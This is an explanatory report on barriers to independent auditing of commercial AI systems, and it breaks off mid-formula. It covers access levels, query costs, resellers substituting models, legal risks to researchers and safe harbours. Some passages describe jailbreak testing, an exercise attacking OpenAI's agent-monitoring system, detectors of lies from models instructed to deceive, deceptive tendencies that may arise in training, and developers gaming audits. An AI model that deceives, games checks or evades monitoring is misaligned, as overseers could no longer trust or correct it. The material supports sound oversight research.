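# Barriers to independent auditing of commercial AI systems: access, data, privacy and the cost of retraining

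## What is an independent audit of an AI system, and what does it require?

An independent audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that makes it, by people who neither built it nor answer to its developer. The auditor checks what the system does, or what the company did, against a stated claim or standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the developer's promise that its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. Financial auditors similarly check accounts using papers that the public never sees. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) proposes the same arrangement for AI, in which the auditor gets access to restricted information, then either vouches for the developer's claim or releases findings in anonymous or aggregated form.

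### Who counts as a third party

By convention there are three kinds of audit. In a first-party audit a company examines its own product, and in a third-party audit an outside body examines it. Writers disagree about what a second-party audit is. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reserves "second party" for the other side of a contract, such as a public agency that checks a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term for contractors whom the developer hires, including the big consulting firms, and counts organisations as third parties only if they have no contract with the developer.

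Few people get inside access to a commercial model without signing an agreement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who share non-public material with outsiders typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public. Under the strict definition, those contracts make all of these examinations second-party, and only people with no inside access would qualify as independent. Brundage and colleagues think a contract does not disqualify an auditor, but they want the financial ties disclosed.

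Definitions differ on whether journalists and academics who test a system from outside are auditing it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access and a definite outcome such as pass or fail. *Addressing the regulatory gap* is less strict and includes any empirical study that compares an algorithm's performance with expected behaviour as part of a wider effort at accountability. The difference matters mostly when a test finds nothing. A fault found with limited access is still real, but a clean result may only mean that the tester lacked the access needed to see a fault.

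### Audits, benchmarks and red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is an attempt to provoke failures using an attacker's methods. Auditors use both, but neither is an audit by itself. A high score on a safety benchmark does not show whether the company tested the version it sells, whether it ran the test several times and published the best run, or whether the questions measure the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says, for example, that a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a biological weapon.

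The Forum classes that kind of check as confirmation, along with re-running the developer's tests and assessing whether its safety conclusions follow from the results. It classes red-teaming as robustness, because the outsiders use their own methods instead of checking the developer's. Brundage and colleagues make similar distinctions. An evaluation measures some property of a system or company, a verification confirms a particular claim, and an audit systematically collects evidence of either kind so that other people can rely on the conclusion.

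An audit can also cover things that test questions cannot measure. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists five things an audit can examine: the system's behaviour and inner workings, the design of its training, the plan for releasing it, the security around it, and the institutions that govern it. Benchmarks cover the first, and red teams cover the first and parts of the fourth.

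### The parts an auditor may need

A commercial chatbot is a production system built around a model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer adds hidden instructions, which the software places before every conversation, and filters that block certain requests and answers. The system may also include tools such as web search, software that routes each question to one of several models, and monitoring for abuse.

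Any of these can change what an audit finds. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the ability or because its hidden instructions forbid the answer. An auditor who cannot read the instructions may mistake the second case for the first. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem they call configuration drift, in which the weights stay the same but the developer relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or changes the routing for some users, and an earlier finding no longer holds. They also warn against judging a company by its flagship model, because a large developer runs many models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

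Other evidence comes from the developer's records. These include the training data, checkpoints (saved copies of the model's state at one point in training) and records of how much computing power each training run used. They also include logs of what users and the system said and did, and internal documents such as test reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Auditors also interview staff, because practice can differ from written policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists more than thirty kinds of source, including casual conversations with employees.

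### Black-, grey- and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. They usually do this through the API, the paid interface that lets outside software query a model. For example, an auditor might submit the same loan application under two hundred different names and compare the replies.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals. A language model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next word and then drawing one, and a grey-box auditor can see those probabilities. If a model gives a certain forbidden one-word answer once in a thousand tries, an auditor who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the interface returns the probability of that word, a single query shows that it is 0.001.

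White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input. Charnock and colleagues mention, for example, that an auditor could look for the internal pattern that goes with lying, then watch for it while the model answers questions. The developer can provide this access while keeping the weights on its own servers, by letting the auditor run tests through a controlled interface.

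The boundaries between these categories are not settled. Charnock and colleagues classify seeing the model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, while the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as grey-box. A statement that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore means little unless it also lists what the auditor could do. Charnock and colleagues also treat information about the model and time to work as separate from access to the model itself. This is sensible, because an auditor with every internal signal but only four days to use them will mostly run existing tests.

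What an auditor needs depends on the question.

| Audit question | What the auditor needs | Where outside questioning falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Is it biased? | Black-box access to the production system for paired queries; logs to see effects on real users; training data to look for the cause | It shows unequal answers to invented cases, not how often users meet them |
| Does it leak personal data? | Black-box access to try to extract records; training data to check them against; logs and security records | A plausible name and address may be made up |
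| Did training follow the stated rules? | Training data, checkpoints, computing records, notes of decisions made during training, staff interviews | The finished model's answers rarely settle how the company trained it |
| Is the safety claim true? | A version with safeguards removed; internal test reports and transcripts; release records; evidence that the tested version is the one on sale | It can refute the claim by finding a failure but cannot check the company's own evidence |

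The training question is the hardest to investigate from outside. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal that Apollo Research published in July 2026 for outside assessment of training runs. Apollo proposes three tiers of material. An assessor would begin with intermediate checkpoints, then examine the training data and the model's recorded attempts at training tasks, and at the deepest tier review what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response. Apollo expects that a tendency to deceive could appear partway through training and then stop being visible before release. If so, tests of the final model, the one version that everybody examines, would miss it.

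### Where the demand came from

In April 2020, before the current chatbots were released, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examined how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their systems. The report, written by researchers from companies, universities and policy institutes, made ten recommendations, two of which bear directly on audits. The first calls only for a task force to "research options for conducting and funding third party auditing". The tenth calls on government funding bodies to "substantially increase funding of computing power resources for researchers in academia", so that those researchers can better verify industry's claims.

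The reasoning behind the tenth recommendation still applies. Academics could already query a company's model remotely without much computing power of their own. The 2020 report argued that running a local copy would make testing easier and might uncover faults that remote queries miss, but some language models were already too large to run on a single computer. The report also argued that academics should be able to repeat a developer's work to check the developer's claims about how much computing power it had used. It did not settle who should pay for audits, but named the audited companies, large firms in the industry and taxpayers as candidates.

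The report's first author, Miles Brundage, was then at OpenAI and later led policy research there. In January 2026, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit to press for independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared alongside the launch.

### Four levels of assurance

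The main contribution of that paper, by Brundage and colleagues, is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Each level indicates how far a sceptical reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion, which depends largely on how much the auditor had to accept without checking.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor queries several versions through an API, reads a limited set of internal documents, talks to key staff and otherwise accepts the company's statements without checking them. This is enough to discover that a model writes working attack code under standard tests, or that the company's documents contradict its policy, but not to discover a system that the company fails to mention.

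AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least and adds grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records and interviews across departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use. Such an audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it relies on the sampled areas being typical and on nobody actively deceiving the auditor.

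AAL-3, high assurance, requires little of that trust. The engagement lasts years, and auditors have white-box access to all models, automated monitoring of changes, and authority to examine any system or decision. Auditors can fairly easily check a document that the company supplies, but showing that the company left nothing out is difficult. The paper therefore emphasizes computing records, because a large block of chip time that no declared project explains may point to a hidden training run.

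AAL-4, very high assurance, is continuous verification meant to work even if the company cheats at every opportunity. The standard comes from arms control, and its intended uses include checking an agreement between the United States and China. The methods include logs that reveal tampering, chips that cryptographically sign evidence of what they are running, surprise inspections, and several audit teams that share no dependencies. A wholly new method of evasion could still succeed.

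They estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

The paper places AAL-1 at the peak of practice as of December 2025, with most work below it because most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. It lists among the first AAL-1 audits a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It concedes that some other industries would not call work at this level an audit. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the upper two levels possibly during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

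Outside reviewers have since gained deeper access to the companies' internal systems. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. That system is an internal control, not a public product, and is the kind of thing AAL-2 is meant to cover. But three weeks on one control is much less than the months-long examination of systems and company practices that AAL-2 requires.

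Several barriers keep auditors near the bottom of the scale. The developer decides who gets access, to which parts and for how long. It keeps weights and training methods secret from competitors and thieves, and the same restrictions apply to auditors. Logs and training data contain private information about people who never agreed to an audit. They also take up storage, and auditors cannot examine records that the company has deleted. Some questions require retraining a model, which takes more computing power than almost any outsider has. People who test without permission can be sued, and privacy and export rules limit what even a willing developer may show. An AAL-2 audit costs a million dollars or more, which most academic groups cannot afford unless somebody else pays.

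## How far can an outsider get without the developer's help?

Anyone with an account and a credit card can send questions to a commercial model and count the answers, which is most of what some audits require. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with different resources and measured how well each one did. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, extra queries and extra computing power for the analysis helped more than access to the model's internals. The models were 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, so the results are little help in estimating how many queries a chatbot audit needs, but they suggest that fairness is a good place for an outsider to start. Deeper access was more useful in the simulations when the task was to catch a developer who fakes its answers.

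### How many queries an answer takes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that screens loan applications approves one group less often than another. The auditor sends n applications from each group and compares the approval rates, p₁ and p₂. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The margin of error is widest when both rates are 50 per cent. In that case, a margin of 2 percentage points requires n = 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.02², or about 4,800 queries per group. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of queries.

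The auditor can use fewer queries by sending each application twice and changing only the name, so that differences between applicants cancel out. If the decision differs in one pair out of ten, about 960 pairs give the same 2-point margin of error, which takes 1,920 queries instead of 9,600.

The earlier calculation for the forbidden one-word answer can also be used in reverse to set an upper limit on the rate of a rare failure. An auditor who sees no failure in 3,000 tries can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The usual shortcut for finding the number of tries needed is to divide three by the rate, so a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tries without a failure. If one failure occurs, the auditor needs about 4,700 tries instead of 3,000 to support the 1 in 1,000 limit.

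Rates this low matter because of volume. A service that answers 100 million requests a day would still produce 100 one-in-a-million failures daily.

In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies tested services that sell access to two mid-sized open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). It recorded charges of under $0.16 for 200 requests, or less than $0.0008 per request. Long answers from the most expensive models cost much more, and the last column below uses a price of five cents each.

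| What the auditor wants to show | Queries | Cost at $0.0008 each | Cost at an assumed $0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two groups, within 2 points | 9,600 | $8 | $480 |
| Gap between two groups, within 1 point | 38,400 | $31 | $1,920 |
| Failure rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $2.40 | $150 |
| Failure rarer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $2,400 | $150,000 |

A graduate student could afford most of these sums. Reading the answers is often the bigger expense. At one minute each, 3 million answers would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Auditors therefore use another model to grade the answers, and its mistakes affect the result. A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the number of queries needed. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms in the largest test, and somebody would have to check them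 by hand. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, also cost more to test because a single trial may run for hours.

These calculations also assume that the test questions resemble what people really ask, which an outsider has little way of knowing. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that none shared information about usage trends. A random sample with no failures also doesn't rule out a deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for the one wording that works and then repeats it.

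### Free credits and who gets them

Some developers give researchers free or cheaper API use, which helps far more with a $150,000 test than with a $150 one. But according to Harrington and Vermeulen, the developer chooses the recipients and can favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes never heard back.

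Two proposals would have someone other than the developer choose which researchers get access. Harrington and Vermeulen ask policymakers to create an access programme with an independent intermediary. Longpre and colleagues suggest partnering with universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot that shares computing resources with academics. Each partner would approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse of its API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. They point to a precedent in social media, where the University of Michigan acts as the intermediary for research on Meta's user data. They admit that a developer could still pick a handful of friendly partners.

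### Which system gave the answers

Collecting thousands of answers takes days or weeks, and the developer may change the model in the meantime. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou were tracking such shifts in ChatGPT by 2023. An auditor who tests one group in the first week and the other in the second may measure an update instead of a bias. Mixing the two groups in random order fixes that error, but the result is still an average over two systems, and nobody can repeat the test on either. Harrington and Vermeulen found that, as of August 2024, most developers offered neither clear version labels nor stable versions, including for filters and other added components.

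Filters cause a second difficulty. Longpre and colleagues note that when a chatbot declines a request, an outsider cannot tell whether a filter caught the question, the model itself refused, or the interface cut off the answer. The cause hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what users experience, but it is very important for predicting what happens when a business customer buys the same model without the filter.

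Routing makes the averages harder to interpret. If a service sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, a failure rate from short test questions mostly describes the small one. A single product name can also cover many configurations. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and reaches users through a website, an API and other companies' products (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that fixing a reported fault requires all of these details and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

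Public documents leave many gaps. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores what the company disclosed about its o3 and o4-mini models. It gives a point for naming the web crawler but none for the size of the training data or the computing power used in the final training run.

### When the seller supplies a different model

All of this assumes that the seller is running the model it advertises. The largest body of evidence that some sellers run a different model concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. People use these services because the official API is expensive or, in countries such as China, unavailable.

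Zhang and colleagues began with the published code of papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 called a shadow API. They searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. They then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and tested the 24 combinations.

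The main test was fingerprinting, in which the tester sends a fixed set of questions designed to bring out differences between models, then finds the closest match to the answers in a reference library. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. The model one service sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the models two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, also open-weight. In three more cases, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were suspiciously far from the reference answers.

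Chance does not explain the 11 mismatches. In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged an honest service 3 per cent of the time, which would produce fewer than one false alarm in 24 on average. But four of the 11 do not look like cheating to save money, because they pointed to a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a seller gains nothing obvious from that.

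Resold models also performed differently from the official version even when their fingerprints matched it. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through all three resellers, although the fingerprints of all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Auditors therefore have good reason to test the official product, since testing through a reseller can make a model look either worse or better than it is. In one attack test, the official Gemini model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67, so an audit through a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

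Zhang and colleagues could use the official API as their reference. An auditor who suspects the official seller needs a different one, which for an open-weight model can be a copy on the auditor's own computer. Even with that copy, small changes are hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy, which stores the weights less precisely and is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of batches of text worked better on larger models, but when the seller used the compressed copy for only a fifth of requests, the test flagged the seller about as often as it would flag an honest one. Asking the model what it is did not help either, since a seller can add a hidden instruction to give a false name.

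*API-TAIL* presents a method for detecting this kind of partial substitution. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely it would be to produce each purchased answer. Honest sellers use different settings, which shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers that still look unusual. With 200 requests and a substitute answering one in ten, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of those the method almost never detected it. This weakness matters because an unannounced update also swaps in a neighbouring version.

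Text tests can also produce false positives. *AgentProv* (2026) cites earlier work that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services selling the open-weight model Llama, but warns that different hidden instructions can make an honest service fail such a test. It instead puts a model in set situations and records which software tools the model uses. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its experiments, but it needs a trusted reference for comparison.

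Outsiders have no copy of a closed model to compare with what the API serves. An audit of GPT-5 through OpenAI's official API therefore describes whatever OpenAI was serving to that account that week. Cai and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the seller recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the advertised model. An auditor can write new questions, but cannot tell from the answers alone whether the seller is doing this.

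### Terms of service, suspended accounts and lawsuits

Many of the most useful tests violate the developer's terms of service. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited common research methods such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The terms are meant to deter misuse, but they make no clear exception for people who want to report a model's flaws.

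The most likely penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. One artist who was testing whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to start again. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

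Developers can also suspend users who are not testing the model. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a security researcher who used OpenAI's models to analyse the software in his own television. In October 2026 OpenAI closed his account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". Eleven days later, after public complaints, it restored the account and apologised. An auditor halfway through a 3,000-query test would have lost those 11 days, and perhaps access to the model version under test.

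Lawsuits are less common but could cost far more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits and criminal charges for accessing a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. Lawyers have not settled how it applies to someone with a valid account who types in a hostile prompt. OpenAI made a related argument when the New York Times sued it over copyright, asking the court to dismiss the case partly on the ground that the newspaper had hacked its model to obtain evidence.

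Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers petitioned in 2023 for an exemption that would let them investigate bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, refused it. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and terms of service, which an exemption would not change. The government reconsiders these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

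The Department of Justice has gone further than the Copyright Office, announcing in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. But security research means finding ways to break into systems, and a test for racist answers or bad medical advice may not qualify. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a platform for rewarding people who report security flaws. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, she says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), Congress likewise encourages companies to protect security researchers but not people who study AI safety.

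### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers offer researchers two safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within published rules, and to waive the terms of service for such research. Under the technical safe harbour, they would promise not to penalise these researchers' accounts, backed by an independent review of research proposals and an appeals process for suspensions. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details private for an agreed period (usually 90 days), stay away from other people's data and avoid disrupting the service.

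They particularly emphasise who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research but reserved that decision for themselves. A researcher whose finding embarrasses the company then depends on that company's goodwill.

The legal promise would not protect attackers who call themselves researchers, because protection depends on what the person did, and a court can examine that afterwards. Somebody who extracted instructions for a weapon and sold them would not have followed the disclosure rules, so they would not be protected. The company can also still block misuse as it happens.

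The technical promise is harder to defend in this way, because a user whose account the company has agreed to leave alone can do harm before anyone reviews the activity. Longpre and colleagues offer two answers. A university or other trusted body could vet researchers in advance and trace their activity through its own API keys, or the company could keep its normal controls and give suspended researchers a fast and transparent appeal. Vetting allows riskier tests but tends to shut out people without an institution behind them, like the artist who tested Midjourney. Anyone could use an appeal, but the suspension would still interrupt their work. An appeal would probably be enough for most bias and accuracy tests. The case for vetting is strongest where a successful test produces something dangerous.

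A company's promise also cannot prevent a criminal charge, however it is worded, because it covers only civil claims by that company. This is a serious concern for image generators, because producing some images, such as sexual images of children, can be a crime whatever the purpose. *FLARE-AI* surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, only one of which gave reporters any guidance on such material.

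Later proposals combine the legal promise with a system for sharing reports, since the same attack often works on several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a standard report form, rules of engagement, safe harbour for testers who follow them, and coordination centres that would forward each report to the organisations concerned. *FLARE-AI* is a working version of the form that lets a reporter send one report to several developers and databases. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Existing forms range from 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems surveyed let the reporter stay anonymous.

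### Which developers offer protection

The most complete protection available is a standard text that companies can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne launched in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards, as well as break-ins. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against the researcher and to support them if somebody else does. It also addresses the problem that Longpre and colleagues raised about good faith, because the company cannot decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith or withdraw protection afterwards over a disagreement. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which calls for better ways for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI, among the recommendations it follows.

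HackerOne's AI safe harbour has two gaps. Adoption is voluntary, and a company has to switch it on, whereas new programmes on the platform get the older safe harbour for security research by default. It also doesn't change the scope of each programme, so a company can adopt it and still list only a few products for testing.

OpenAI widened its safe harbour in 2024 to include academic research on model safety, after seeing a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. In its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" that followed its policy. It now also runs a bounty for safety problems, including harmful actions by its agents. That programme excludes jailbreaks, some of which OpenAI handles through private campaigns. OpenAI also selects outside experts for a red-teaming network, and CyberScoop reports that some members spend as little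 as five to ten hours a year on the work.

Anthropic is more restrictive about publication. In its disclosure policy, it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company, and it decides "at our sole discretion" whether a reported vulnerability exists. In May 2026, the HackerOne listing for its older disclosure programme, since replaced by a bounty, showed the standard security safe harbour but not the AI one. Anthropic also pays researchers for finding ways around Claude's safeguards through a separate model safety bounty, but they must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

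Smaller companies mostly offer outsiders less support. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Traditional security problems were in scope 91 per cent of the time, harmful output 45 per cent, jailbreaks 27 per cent and hallucinations (made-up facts) 17 per cent. An outsider who finds that a company's chatbot invents medical advice therefore often doesn't know where to report it or what protection applies, whereas one who finds a way into the company's database usually does.

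## How much more does deeper access reveal?

Some facts about a model may never show up in its answers, even if a safe harbour lets an outsider keep asking questions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. They want rigorous audits to include white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access to the developer's code, documents, training data and internal test results.

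Casper and colleagues' main argument is that almost all possible inputs remain untested, no matter how many harmless answers an auditor collects. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can run paired conversations and look for differences. They point out that a white-box auditor could also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. This failure would be evidence about untested conversations too, although a weak classifier could miss information that the model does represent.

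White-box access also provides gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output. An auditor can use them to find inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from an open-weight model, then tried the attacks on the closed models. Outsiders therefore already get some of the benefit of gradients. It is harder for them to imitate fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove.

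*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Such access produces concrete evidence of how the system behaves, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues surveyed existing techniques but did not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit. Several later experiments have measured this.

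### An experiment on three kinds of audit

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a detector, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They varied the detector's depth of access to the model, its number of queries and its number of parameters. At the lowest access level, it received only the model's final answer. The next level added the model's numerical confidence, and further levels added hidden layers (the successive stages of the model's calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

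The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average decisions for two groups. The second was to detect when a dishonest developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made these substitutions hard to spot by picking a similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The third was to tell lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

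They scored the last two tasks by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More queries | Larger detector | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error, on a scale from 0 to 1) | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger detectors | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
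| Substituted answers (AUROC) | Help up to about 100 per model, but only with access beyond the final answer | Little gain beyond the smallest detectors | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies (AUROC) | Add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |

The results differ because the useful information is in different places. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. The benefit of a larger detector may partly reflect the design of the experiment, since an auditor can subtract one approval rate from the other without a neural network.

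A yes-or-no prediction, by contrast, doesn't reveal which input produced it. Detectors given only predictions scored 0.50 on substituted answers, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Detecting a substituted answer would have required prior information about how the model responds to each input. Access to hidden layers helped because the activations came from the substituted input and did not match the query. Adding the middle layer barely raised the score, but adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05, plausibly because that layer keeps details that later layers lose.

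Even so, an average of 0.69 with every layer visible is far from reliable. Goyal and colleagues also assumed that the cheating developer hands over real activations from the substituted input. A developer who fakes answers might fake activations too, although the researchers expect this to be harder across many layers.

In lie detection, having more transcripts partly made up for having less access to the model. Detectors given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of detectors given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Detectors given both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. A developer could therefore provide most of the benefit of deeper access by exposing a single layer. The value of access also depended on the model. Detectors that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access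 added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral.

These scores are for the kind of lie the detectors were trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. When the lie involved a model changing its choice of answer under pressure, the detectors did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Extra transcripts often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. The detectors may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie. Auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.98 to what they can expect.

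The substitution task, like the fairness task, used only small classifiers trained on synthetic data, which are a poor guide to commercial chatbots. In the paper, "compute" means the size of the detector, so the results can't be used to estimate the cost of retraining a model. Every detector learned from labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem usually doesn't have.

### When developers change their answers for the auditor

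Developers could show the auditor a better-behaved model than the one users get, which is a cruder manipulation than substituting an input. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) cites two cases involving Meta. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study. Such discrepancies do not prove that anyone meant to mislead the researchers, but an auditor who sees only the model's answers has trouble telling an accident from a deception.

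Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always pass the audit if it knows how the auditor will check its answers. The auditor accepts answers that are both fair and plausible for the task. Some answers must meet both conditions, because otherwise the auditor would know the result before starting. A company that knows the test can therefore give those answers, whatever its real model does. This is a problem for any audit that relies on a public dataset.

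A private dataset gives the auditor a better chance of catching a company that changes its answers to look fair. The auditor might collect posts that any reasonable moderation system should allow, and keep the list secret. The company's changes may then produce errors on that list. Let δ be the distance between the auditor's own labels and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers, and τ the amount of error that the auditor tolerates. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of catching the company rises from zero to certainty as δ/τ goes from 0 to 1. A stricter auditor, with a smaller τ, catches more cheating but may accuse an honest company whose model is inaccurate.

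A company can also pass with one model and deploy another afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness this could add if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the cases that the auditor checked. In the worst case, the gap between the groups grows by at least

(N − B) / s

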